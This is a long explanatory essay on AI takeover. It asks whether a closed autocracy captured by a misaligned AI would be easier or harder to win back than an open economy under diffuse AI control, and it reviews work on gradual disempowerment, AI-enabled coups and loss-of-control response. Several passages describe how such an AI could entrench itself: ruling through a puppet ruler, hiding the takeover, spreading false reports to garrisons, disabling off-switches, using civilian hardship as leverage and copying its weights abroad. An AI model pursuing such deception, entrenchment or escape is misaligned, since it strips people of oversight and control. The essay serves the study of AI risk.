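# Would a closed autocracy run by a misaligned AI be easier to win back than an open economy?

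## The question and its background

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effective control over a state or a society, so that the people in it can no longer overrule them. Much of the writing on the subject treats takeover as something that would happen to humanity as a whole. A narrower question concerns closed autocracies, which are states ruled by one person or a small group, with little independent civil society and tightly controlled contact with the outside. If an AI took over such a state, would people find it easier or harder to win back than an open economy in which AI systems had gained similar control?

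In this scenario, a ruler hands administration to AI systems, beginning with tax records and ration lists, and later gives them control of the cameras, the police files and the machines that patrol the streets. The ruler has sound reasons for this, since software can't be bribed and has no family ties to the army. After some years a single system, or a group of linked ones, reads every report, drafts most of the orders and directs the machines that carry them out. By then it is pursuing its own goals. The ruler may be under guard, or may still sign decrees each morning without knowing that the AI has already ruled out the alternatives. Outwardly little has changed, and the country still buys its chips and spare parts abroad, burns imported fuel and depends on a handful of factories.

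### Misaligned AI and the captured state

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals line by line; its goals, if it has any, come from its training. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains why some people expect this to cause trouble. On this view, some systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, either because designers find that useful or because training happens to produce it. Such a system has a reason to acquire money, computing power and political authority, because these help with almost any goal (the literature calls this instrumental convergence). And nobody has yet solved the technical problem of making sure those goals are good.

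Bales does not consider this proof. He calls the case for the more radical outcomes speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Experts disagree sharply. Of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun has dismissed the existential threat from AI as "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously. The question of winning a state back assumes that a misaligned AI already holds power and concerns how long that power would last.

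Bales argues that an AI has a motive to rule over people only within a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not overpower anyone, while a stronger one would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. He leaves open whether the zone exists, since any system strong enough to rule might already be strong enough not to need anyone. The AI in the scenario above falls within the zone because it commands the police but still needs foreigners to sell it chips and local people to mend the power lines. A self-sufficient AI, one that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely without human labour, would not depend on people in these ways.

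In an automated state, AI systems and machines do most of the administration, surveillance and policing. A captured state is an automated closed autocracy controlled by a misaligned AI, either openly or through a human ruler. An AI-enabled coup is different because people use AI to seize power for themselves.

Parts of an automated state already exist. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari recalls that the Securitate, communist Romania's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not follow everyone all the time. Surveillance by cameras and software needs far fewer people. Harari's present-day example is Iran, where facial recognition identifies women who drive without a hijab and the authorities may then confiscate the car.

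Some governments are moving their administration in the same direction. In August, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, aims to convert half of its government operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years. By late November, 17 partners had joined the programme, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). This is still a long way from the scenario. The programme's motto is "Human leads, AI enables", its target covers at most half of the work, and the Emirates depend on trade with the whole world, so they are a poor model of a closed country. But they show that a government without competitive national elections can set out to automate itself quickly and publicly.

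### Control without a centre

An AI takeover of a pluralistic economy is harder to picture than one of an autocracy. A pluralistic economy has many independent firms, suppliers, courts and public bodies, none of which controls the rest, so a takeover need not involve capturing the national leadership. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari told Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, that AI systems already decide who gets a loan, who gets a job and what happens to students, and that armies will use them to choose targets. Spread control is AI control exercised through many such systems, with no single centre. Even if a bank replaced its lending model and a court struck down a hiring tool, people might still be unable to change the country's general direction. Spread control could arrive through a deliberate campaign or through gradual disempowerment, the slow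 loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less.

Bales distinguishes domination (illegitimate power over people) from incapacitation, where people lose the means to build a decent life, and from disenfranchisement, where humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. Most inhabitants of a closed autocracy already live under domination, so capture by an AI would change who dominates them, and some might not notice for a long time. It would not disenfranchise humanity, because everyone outside the border would still govern themselves. AI control spread through a large open economy could come much closer to disenfranchisement, since there might be no comparable group outside it that could help.

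### Harari's argument that dictators are the easier target

In his book *Nexus* (2024) and the interviews around it, Harari made the best-known case for worrying about autocracies first. He told Gardels that a dictatorship is a centralised information network, in which reports flow to one hub and orders come back from it. A democracy is a distributed network, in which firms, associations and private people take most decisions without asking the capital. Whoever controls the person at the hub of a dictatorship therefore controls the whole of it. That person is often isolated and suspicious, and many courtiers, eunuchs and counsellors in history learned to manipulate such rulers. An AI that selects what the ruler reads would be better placed to do this than any of them.

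Manipulating the leader achieves less in a democracy. Harari told Spotmedia that if an AI learned to manipulate the US president, it might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press, large corporations and campaigning groups, whereas in an authoritarian system it needs to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He added that autocrats have always had more to fear from their subordinates than from their people. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them.

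In *Nexus*, Harari therefore warns that dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to the book, quotes this line from the tenth chapter and stresses that he means it as a warning, not a prediction. The guide also describes his view that a dictator who relies on AI may become its puppet, while one who sets up institutions to supervise the AI creates bodies that can limit the dictator too. Harari has said elsewhere that the only thing preventing such a takeover of an authoritarian regime is that its leaders do not yet trust the algorithm enough.

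Harari's example of the Roman emperors shows that a court is a dangerous place, but not that autocracies fall to insiders more easily than democracies do, because he counts only autocracies, and democratic revolution was hardly an option in imperial Rome. Deceiving a ruler is also not enough to control a state as long as human officers receive the orders and can stall, misread or refuse them. Once machines carry out the orders, control of the center does bring control of the rest, so Harari's argument is much stronger for an automated state than for the autocracies of the past.

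In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch accepts half of Harari's view and rejects the rest. Authoritarian states govern through fear of punishment and through loyalty to the nation, party or cause. Neither works on an AI agent, which can't be jailed or frightened and can only simulate devotion. It can also move across borders and multiply. Veitch therefore expects AI to make such states less secure in the long run, even if it helps them watch their citizens.

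But Veitch has no more faith in the courts and legislatures on which Harari relies. He argues that the law of capitalist democracies has long authorised unaccountable private power and will do the same for AI. He cites the technology chief of Palantir, a data company, who said in 2021 that its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". Harari partly agrees. He told Gardels that even in capitalist societies, single giant companies are taking over one field after another. Veitch is writing legal theory about whether institutions can hold AI to account, not about how easily an AI could seize them. His argument still weakens any assumption that the obstacles in a democracy will stay independent of one another, because Congress, the courts and the newspapers would no longer be separate checks on an AI if they all took advice from the same one.

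### Gaining control and keeping it

Harari's argument is about how an AI could take control of a state. People can easily mistake it for an argument about how bad the result would be, but a state can be easy to capture and also easy to win back. Quick seizures of power have led to both short and long rule. Two of Rome's four emperors in the year 69, Otho and Vitellius, took the throne and lost it within months. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in about two days in 1917, and their party then ruled for more than seventy years.

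Gaining control and keeping it depend on different conditions. Gaining control depends on how many people or institutions the AI has to deceive or bypass, and on how much access they have already given it. Keeping control depends on working machines, electricity, fuel, people who still do as they are told, and neighbours who cannot or will not interfere. A rough way to combine the two is to multiply the chance of capture by how long control would last. Suppose, using invented figures, that a closed autocracy had a 10 per cent chance of capture and the AI then held on for five years on average. The expected time under AI rule would be half a year. For an open economy with a 2 per cent chance of capture, where control lasted fifty years, it would be one year. Harari could be right about the chance of capture in each case, and the open economy would still be the greater worry. This calculation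 leaves out how many people live in each place and what an AI might do to its neighbours in the meantime, but it shows that we need separate evidence about how long control would last.

### What winning a state back could mean

People discussing the second number tend to confuse three separate events. In degradation, the AI's means of control decline because nobody replaces what wears out or runs out. In a cut-off, outsiders deliberately stop the supply of chips, parts, fuel, services or network links. In a reversal, humans regain effective control from the AI. Degradation and cut-offs can both happen without a reversal.

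A hypothetical captured state has 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, when its neighbours cut it off completely. Three years later, half of the accelerators have failed and there is only enough diesel for a quarter of the patrols. The AI stops watching the villages, shuts down the universities' computers and concentrates its remaining resources on the capital, the arsenals and the grain stores. The cut-off has degraded the AI's capacity and left the people poorer and hungrier, but they still cannot overrule the AI, because it can keep control of the food and weapons without watching every village.

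Reversal can also happen without any decay. A few technicians might cut the power to the main data centre in the first month, while every chip in it still worked. Reversal does not necessarily bring freedom. If the old ruler's generals cut the power, humans would be governing again, but the country would be the autocracy it was before. Bales makes the related point that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different case from the loss of democratic control.

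### What kind of evidence there is

No AI runs a state today, so all the evidence is indirect, and some of it applies to a captured state better than the rest. Failure records for chips and servers in large data centres apply well, because hardware ages in much the same way whoever controls it, though an owner with no hope of replacements would treat it more gently. Past attempts to keep technology out of particular countries show what smugglers and middlemen can do for a determined buyer, but they are a weaker guide to how governments would behave if the buyer were an AI that frightened all of them. Autocracies that ran short of fuel and electricity are the nearest political parallel, but their rulers had to feed soldiers and keep them loyal, and an AI with automated police might not have to. The evidence for the open economy comes from economies that lost vital factories to war, accident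 or disaster, where people and firms made the repairs with nothing inside the system working against them. The weakest evidence concerns how soon an AI could do without outside supply, because it rests on forecasts about machines that nobody has built yet.

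## The case that a captured closed state is easier to win back

The argument is that some of the features that make a dictatorship easy to capture also make it easy to win back. An AI that took over a closed autocracy would gain its cameras, police and treasury, but it would also depend, as the old regime did, on foreign chips, foreign spare parts and a handful of factories that nobody inside the country could rebuild quickly. People in other countries could stop selling it those chips and parts. In an open economy run by many AI systems, no border would separate people from the systems, and if they switched the systems off they might also stop their own food deliveries.

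Writers on AI risk seldom make the whole argument in one place. Parts of it turn up in work on deterrence between AI powers, on fragile states and on the slow loss of human control, usually from authors with a different question in mind. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. The AI inherits the captured state's dependence on imports, because taking over a government does not create a chip industry.
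2. The chips, power stations and factories that keep the AI in control sit in a few places, where its opponents could find and disable them.
3. Capable people remain outside the state, with governments, armies and industries that the AI does not control.
4. Those people would lose less by cutting the captured state off than by switching off AI in their own economies.

### The support for the premises

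The state in this scenario needs imports almost by definition, because it starts out buying its chips and parts abroad. The best published support for this premise concerns chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that only a few companies can make the processors that run the most advanced models. It proposes that governments treat these chips like enriched uranium, as a scarce physical input that officials can count, track and keep away from terrorists and small pariah states. It does not discuss controlling diesel or electrical transformers this way, and whether a state must import those depends on the country. An oil exporter with its own refineries could lose its chip suppliers without ever running short of fuel.

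The same authors make most of the case that an AI's hardware is an easy target. Most AI computing power sits in large data centres, and they argue that nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. They expect a worried rival to begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as extorting an insider into tampering with the model, and then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes would be a later step, but they think these would probably be unnecessary.

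But Hendrycks and colleagues are discussing a superpower's attempt to build superintelligence, which would need one of the largest computers in the world. An AI that only had to run a small country's police and ration lists might need far less computing power, and they accept that smaller underground sites pose fewer engineering problems. A captured state could perhaps hide its essential machines in a few tunnels, though its power stations and ports would be harder to hide.

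Hendrycks and colleagues assume that people outside the captured state would be willing to act. If a rival state lost control of a powerful AI, every other state's survival would be at risk, so some of them would try to disable the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only once it has no realistic way to restore its influence. By that standard, the loss of one country is far from permanent, as long as the rest of the world does not depend on the same AI.

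The weakest of the four claims is that cutting off a captured autocracy would do less harm than switching off AI across an open economy, because the literature describes only the second harm. Several authors say that switching off AI across an economy would be ruinous. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, includes a story in which even the best-case shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. None of these authors estimates what outsiders would lose by cutting off a captured autocracy. The loss should be small if the country was nearly closed already, and much larger if it sold a mineral that everyone needed or had nuclear weapons to threaten its neighbours with. That leaves out the people inside the country, who would go without fuel and medicine and have no say in the decision.

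Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that outsiders could weaken the AI while suffering losses they might accept. Winning the state back also requires somebody to take advantage of that weakness, such as mutinous technicians, a surviving army unit or a foreign force.

### Single points of failure

The premise about concentration is a claim about single points of failure, which are parts whose loss stops the whole system because nothing else can do their job. A country with only one refinery has a single point of failure, and so does a country with ten refineries that all use the same imported catalyst.

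A few such weak points can together make it likely that a closed state loses something it needs. In an example with invented figures, the state needs accelerators, diesel, parts for its power stations and batteries for its patrol machines. It gets each from a single source, and each source has an even chance of being lost within a year, independently of the others. The probability that the state keeps all four for the year is 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent.

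An open economy needs the same four inputs but has three independent sources for each, and each source still has a 50 per cent chance of failing. It loses an input only if all three sources fail, which has a probability of 0.5^3, or 12.5 per cent. It therefore has an 87.5 per cent chance of keeping any one input, and its chance of keeping all four is (1 − 0.5^3)^4, or about 59 per cent. Engineers would say that the four inputs are in series, because the system needs all of them, and that the three sources of each input are in parallel, because any one of them is enough.

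Real failures are often not independent. The three diesel suppliers might all ship through one port. If they failed only when that port closed, three suppliers would be no better than one, and an economy with the same problem in all four inputs would again have a 6 per cent chance of keeping them all. The chance is higher if suppliers share only part of their risk. Suppose each input has its own port with a 20 per cent chance of closing, and each supplier also has a separate 37.5 per cent chance of failing, so that its overall risk is still 50 per cent. The economy then has about a 33 per cent chance of keeping all four inputs.

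The results change when one cause affects every input at once. If a total blockade has a 50 per cent chance of happening and nothing else can go wrong, the closed state and the open economy each have a 50 per cent chance of keeping all their inputs. The closed state does better than it did with independent failures, because its failures now fall in the same years instead of being spread over many. The open economy does a little worse, because its extra suppliers do not help in a total blockade.

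| How sources fail | One source per input | Three sources per input |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6% | 59% |
| Each input's sources share a 20% risk | 6% | 33% |
| Each input's sources always fail together | 6% | 6% |
| One event takes everything or nothing | 50% | 50% |

*Chance of keeping all four inputs for a year. All figures are invented.*

A deliberate cut-off is a shared cause of this kind. A captured state with suppliers in three countries is well protected against a fire or bankruptcy at one supplier, but much less protected if the three governments agree to stop sales on the same day. The case for easy recovery therefore depends less on the captured state having few suppliers than on outsiders being able to act together.

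The calculation also assumes that losing any one input would remove the AI from power. But the AI could ration what it had left and stay in power, so 6 per cent is its chance of keeping full supplies, which is lower than its chance of keeping control.

### Hubs and fragile states

A well-known result about networks supports part of this reasoning and complicates the rest. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. One kind had its links spread fairly evenly, while the other had a small number of hubs with a great many links and most points with only a few. They deleted points either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps needed to get from one remaining point to another.

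In the network with hubs, deleting 5 per cent of the points at random did not change the average distance between points, and a large connected cluster survived even when 45 per cent were gone. When the physicists instead removed the best-connected 5 per cent, the average distance doubled, and at about 18 per cent the network broke into isolated fragments. The even network broke into fragments at about 28 per cent, whether they removed points at random or started with the best connected.

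A captured state that sends every report and order through one capital probably resembles the network with hubs. It could survive years of ordinary breakdowns in the provinces but collapse soon after somebody disabled a few critical buildings. People who knew which buildings to attack would therefore have a better chance of winning the state back than people who waited for the equipment to wear out.

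But the result does not distinguish closed states from open ones. Albert and colleagues also found hubs in a map of the internet, which has no central owner. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent of its points more than tripled the average distance between the rest. They remarked that their results went against the common expectation that networks with distributed management resist attack better. An open economy can have many independent firms and still rely on a few hubs, as the whole world does for advanced chips. However, the simulations did not include repairs or new links, whereas firms that lose a supplier usually look for another.

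In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the intelligence scholar Gregory Treverton reached a similar view of states from political history. They name five sources of fragility: a centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, a lack of political change and no record of surviving earlier shocks. They add that these compound, so a country with two of them is more than twice as badly off as a country with one. Centralisation reduces small local troubles, such as a provincial boss stealing public money, but turns mistakes at the top into national disasters.

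Their main example is Syria, which looked stable before 2011 and then fell into civil war, while Lebanon, always in turmoil, survived the war next door. Taleb had written in 2007 that calm dictatorships such as Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy did. Another of their examples is Greece, where colonels seized a highly centralised state in 1967. Italy had similar unrest, but its centres of power lay too far apart for one group of officers to take them all. This comparison matters most for winning a state back, because if centralisation puts the levers of power in one place, people trying to remove an AI can find them there too.

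A captured state would clearly be centralised and would probably lack a varied economy, but the other markers fit it less well. Taleb and Treverton value political change partly because it removes leaders before their cronies become entrenched, and an AI may have no cronies. Debt would hardly matter either, because nobody would lend to such a state.

The history is also less clear than it looked in 2015, because Bashar al-Assad held on in Damascus for almost ten more years and Lebanon's banking system collapsed in 2019. Taleb and Treverton say that no method can show with high confidence whether a country is stable. They use "fragility" to mean a tendency to suffer from disorder, which is different from a tendency to return to better government. They say that Egypt went back to military rule after its revolution, and that the other dictatorships touched by the Arab Spring fell into varying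 degrees of chaos.

### Why spread control may be hard to undo

A captured state could be fragile and still be harder to win back than an open economy, if control spread across the open economy were easy to remove. The argument needs a reason to think such control would be hard to remove. Three accounts offer one, and in each, AI systems gain control of an open society without any of them having to seize it.

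*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives governments a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them too far. We tend to overlook this second kind of influence because we have never seen a society without it.

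If AI systems can do people's work more cheaply, people's influence over the economy and the government weakens step by step, even if nobody plans it and no AI seeks power. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so their preferences count for less in the market. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs.

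Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one part of society tries to correct another, as pluralists hope it will, it can make things worse. If a government taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income, for example, citizens can buy food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. They are safe only while it acts in their interest. Companies that have escaped human control can also influence the institutions meant to correct them, by using their money to change the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

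The support for this conclusion is mostly reasoning about incentives, without measurements of how far the process has gone or how strong each pressure is. The claim of irreversibility also requires the economy, the culture and the state all to fail at about the same time. The same reasoning about incentives applies to autocracies, since even a totalitarian ruler has needed people to staff the secret police, and automation removes that need.

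Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar slide, including a stage they call "irreversible entanglement". AI systems begin by writing emails, then supervise departments, and end up managing supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Companies then need more AI to keep pace with each other. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential services without risking their collapse, just as nobody can shut off the power grid without immense harm. Armies face the same difficulty, because a country that took AI out of its defences would be vulnerable to countries that had not.

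This argument is about both cost and skill. A rich society can pay a high cost if it has to, but lost skills are harder to replace. A port that let its last human schedulers go ten years ago can turn off its scheduling software in a second, but ships will queue outside until somebody learns the job again. Similar delays across hospitals, water companies and food wholesalers could be deadly. Still, "irreversible" is too strong, because a slow and painful recovery counts as a way back under the test that Sienicki and Sienicki use. A society that kept some people trained to work without AI would recover faster.

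Andrew Critch adds that there may be no one to remove. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he compares the problem to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still gets there. Critch thinks some economic processes work the same way, so realigning or shutting down one AI system or company would not change where the whole economy was heading.

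Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Software first takes over the work of managers, because companies that use it make quicker and better deals. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and transport then trade more and more with each other, until together they can keep going without human workers or customers. Critch tells three versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one, engineers do in another, and banks manage to keep up in the third. All three end the same way because firms that automate outcompete those that don't.

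In the version with the capable banks, governments do try to intervene. Countries with loose rules attract the automated firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. By the time people ask their governments to close the firms down, the governments cannot find a way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch offers these as stories, not forecasts. One could object that a company whose software really served its shareholders would tell them what was going wrong and stop. That is a fair doubt about how such a web could arise from well-behaved AI, but it matters less here, because the question of winning back an economy assumes that the AI systems controlling it are misaligned.

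Critch and Russell compare this dependence to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and in many places now find very hard to close down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have influenced the regulators. Critch and Russell also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up defending the trees. These comparisons illustrate dependence but don't show that it is permanent. Governments have regulated oil and tobacco, though late and incompletely.

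### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on AI takeover and AI-enabled coups, accepts much of this account but doubts the outcome. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he points out that slow problems leave time to respond. If an AI or a small group seizes power suddenly, the danger may become obvious only once it is too late, whereas a gradual loss of influence would become visible over years. People would come to understand the problem far better than anyone does today, and they could use powerful AI to help them deal with it. They would also all have a strong reason to act if everyone stood to lose.

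Davidson also doubts that people would run out of resources. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies, land and machines, and receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than half and give the revenue to people. He expects a small number of owners to become extremely powerful, which worries him a good deal. But owners who can still give orders to their AI systems have not lost control to them, and he cannot see how the leaders of the largest states and AI companies would all let themselves be pushed aside.

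The "flash crash" of 2010 is a small example in his favour. Trading programs from many firms reacted to each other and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Critch and Russell note that no one in particular was responsible and that people still managed to step in and reverse the damage, but they warn that this may not always be possible. In 2010 human managers still ran the exchanges and had the authority to undo trades. Under spread control, people would have given up exactly this kind of position.

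Davidson's argument depends heavily on AI not being severely misaligned, since only then does he expect it to help people respond. He takes the gradual scenario to involve AI that serves people imperfectly but does not sabotage them. He thinks this middle state might not last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment and would either make steady progress or be misaligned enough to fake it. If they faked it, the world would face an ordinary but slow takeover attempt.

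His reply therefore works well against spread control that comes about through drift, but badly if a misaligned AI brings it about on purpose. Then people would be asking for advice from the systems they needed to remove, and those systems would have strong reason to say nothing was wrong.

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the view he rejects, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for sale. Customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. They hear warnings as attacks on their status and ignore the studies that support them. The people who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they own a smaller share of the economy each year. Fewer and fewer people can see the strong reason everyone has to act. He still guesses that,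 if researchers did solve alignment, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### Redundancy works for whoever is in control

On the invented figures for the four inputs, people trying to remove an AI would have a better chance in the closed state. The chance that at least one input will fail within the year is 94 per cent there, compared with 41 per cent in the open economy. The figures are the same as before, but the open economy's spare suppliers now benefit the AI.

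Redundancy also makes AI control of an open economy harder to remove. When fire destroys a factory, its customers buy from another. Similarly, if a court bans one AI lender, borrowers go to another, and the ban achieves very little if that lender runs on a similar system. To end control that is spread across the economy, people would have to remove AI from most lenders, employers and agencies at roughly the same time. Meanwhile, firms with the same commercial reasons as before would build new systems to fill the gaps.

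This symmetry could fail in two ways. First, spare suppliers protect an AI only if AI also controls the spares. If one lender in three still employed human loan officers, banning the other two would send borrowers to people, and the redundancy would help humans instead. Second, the AI systems might share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that institutions relying on the same models or infrastructure can fail together. If most of an economy ran on copies of one model, a single flaw or forced update might reach all of them, and the three parallel sources would behave like one. Using a variety of models would remove that shared weakness, but it would also make the systems less likely to all pursue the same goal.

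An open economy without human-run alternatives or a shared weakness would be hard to win back, because the resilience that benefits its people would also protect the AI. If the economy can lose a power company or a chip supplier and carry on, so can an AI that controls it, and people could not take away the AI's spare suppliers without giving up their own.

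## The case that a captured closed state is harder to win back

Shortages alone would not free a captured state. Somebody would have to disobey an order, cut a cable or send troops across the border, and automation and secrecy would leave few people able to do so. This is the main reason to expect a captured state to last. An open economy would still have judges, competing companies and workers who can manage without AI.

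### Nobody left to refuse

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, clerks who will process arrest warrants and engineers who will keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu and joined the crowds, and he fled the capital the same day. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check. Robots and drones that obey a single person could replace soldiers, and AI systems could do the work of anyone who went on strike. A leader who came to power with human allies could later replace them too.

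The paper is about people who use AI to seize countries, including established democracies, but most of its reasoning still holds if the commander is an AI. It also describes how plotters who relied on an AI that only pretended to share their aims might succeed in a coup and then lose power to the AI.

The machines would not have to replace the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from stepping in. Plotters often do this by making their success look inevitable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system, and conspirators hack it so that it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. An AI that ran a closed country's communications could tell each garrison that all the others had given in, without having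 to hack anything.

All of this requires machines far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written in April 2025, including robots that can do the jobs of soldiers and manual labourers without help. Until the AI can run the state without human workers, they can still threaten its control. It might have no human soldiers left to change sides, but the electricians who mend its power lines could still refuse to work.

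Automated forces also have a weakness that human ones lack. Forethought warns that if AI from one developer designs most of a country's military systems in a hurry, the systems may share so much software that a few flaws could compromise most of them. That warning concerns attacks on a country's own government, but foreign hackers could use the same kind of flaw against a captured state. A single flaw might stop every patrol machine in the country in one night, which bribery could not have done to the Securitate's 40,000 agents. How much this helps depends on whether the hackers or the AI are better at finding flaws, and a capable AI would have had years to search its own software.

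One proposed safeguard is a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that works whatever the AI has learned to do. The proposal is meant for democracies, but an autocrat who feared his own security forces would also want such a switch. An AI that took over would presumably disconnect it. But if the ruler still believed he was in charge, tampering with the switch might expose the AI.

### A takeover that nobody notices

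If the old ruler still appears on television and signs the decrees, outsiders may not know that an AI has taken control. Forethought discusses a similar problem called secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve an institution while serving someone else. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations using models known as sleeper agents, which hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. If AI systems design their successors, they could pass on a hidden aim. Auditors may miss it, especially if their own AI is weaker than the developer's or if they cannot see how the developer trained the model. A closed autocracy would probably not let independent auditors in.

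Governments might struggle to respond even to an open attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times with different players. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president during a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and came to see identifying the attacker as one of their most urgent needs.

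The players at least had an attack to investigate. A captured state might give outsiders nothing so clear, because a purge, a sealed border and a new network of cameras look the same whether the ruler or an AI ordered them. A government that accused a foreign dictator of being an AI's puppet would need evidence from inside his palace. Without it, his allies could dismiss the accusation as an excuse for regime change and keep selling him chips. The AI could break up a cut-off by leaving only two or three important suppliers in doubt.

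But secrecy also limits what the AI can do. It has to keep the ruler alive and convincing, let him meet ambassadors, and avoid doing anything he would never have ordered. When he dies, it has to manage the succession without revealing itself. Outsiders can also restrict trade without knowing who is in charge, since governments already limit chip sales to countries whose human rulers they distrust.

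However, a hidden AI could get a cut-off lifted if it had been imposed for ordinary political reasons. Governments usually offer to lift sanctions if the target changes its behaviour, and the AI could accept the offer in the ruler's name. It could release some prisoners or close a missile site, and regain its suppliers without giving up anything it needed.

Control spread across an open economy could be even harder to detect, because it might build up over years without a distinct moment of takeover. But in an open society, journalists, researchers and rival companies can look for it and publish what they find. In a closed state, the AI would control the files and could have people arrested for asking questions.

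### Weapons, borders and hostages

An AI that captures a state gains its army, its border guards and the legal power to make people work. These would get in the way of most plans for stopping an AI that has escaped control. Ross Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out such a plan. He lists five things that an advanced AI needs in order to survive: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Responders would contain the AI by taking these away, in steps that match the danger:

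- Class 0 measures are local and affect no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres, cut networks and disable robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production across wide areas. People would accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher notes that the Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach and control. In a captured state, the AI is the authority and its machines guard that infrastructure. Outsiders would have to act from a distance by imposing embargoes, cutting cables, or launching cyberattacks or missiles. He adds that an AI would need all five things to operate worldwide, but some of them could be enough for it to survive in one region. His plan leaves out international politics, although he recognises that stopping an entrenched AI would require either cooperation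 between countries or violations of their sovereignty.

Cutting off the country would hurt its people before it hurt the AI. If the AI decided who got diesel, hospitals would run out before the patrols did. Foreign governments would see pictures of hungry children while the data centre still had power, and many of their own citizens would ask them to relent. The AI could deliberately make the suffering worse to increase this pressure. If the state had nuclear weapons, its neighbours would also have to consider what the AI might do with them as its position weakened.

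With the borders closed, the AI could order miners and electricians to work and punish their families if they refused. But its need for their labour is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody inside would be left to act, since they could work slowly, hide spare parts or let a transformer burn out. The most likely captured state would use machines instead of soldiers for patrols but still need engineers to run its power stations. Resistance would then depend on far fewer people than in Romania in 1989, and the AI could watch each of them closely.

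The harm to civilians also has to be weighed against the harm of removing AI from the rest of the world. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water. A complete blockade of a country of 20 million people would be cruel, but it would directly affect far fewer people. Governments might still find the blockade harder to approve, because they would be choosing to harm foreigners to prevent a danger that their own voters might not believe in.

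### Copies beyond the border

Winning back the country might not defeat the AI, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Peter Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) why a dangerous model is so hard to recall. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If outsiders cut the network links a week after a takeover, they could easily be too late to stop a copy from leaving the country.

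Deleting the model might leave copies behind. Developers normally train a large model on many machines and save many versions along the way, so copies exist even before anyone steals one. Someone with access to the hardware might also extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. Even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove this to its rivals. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

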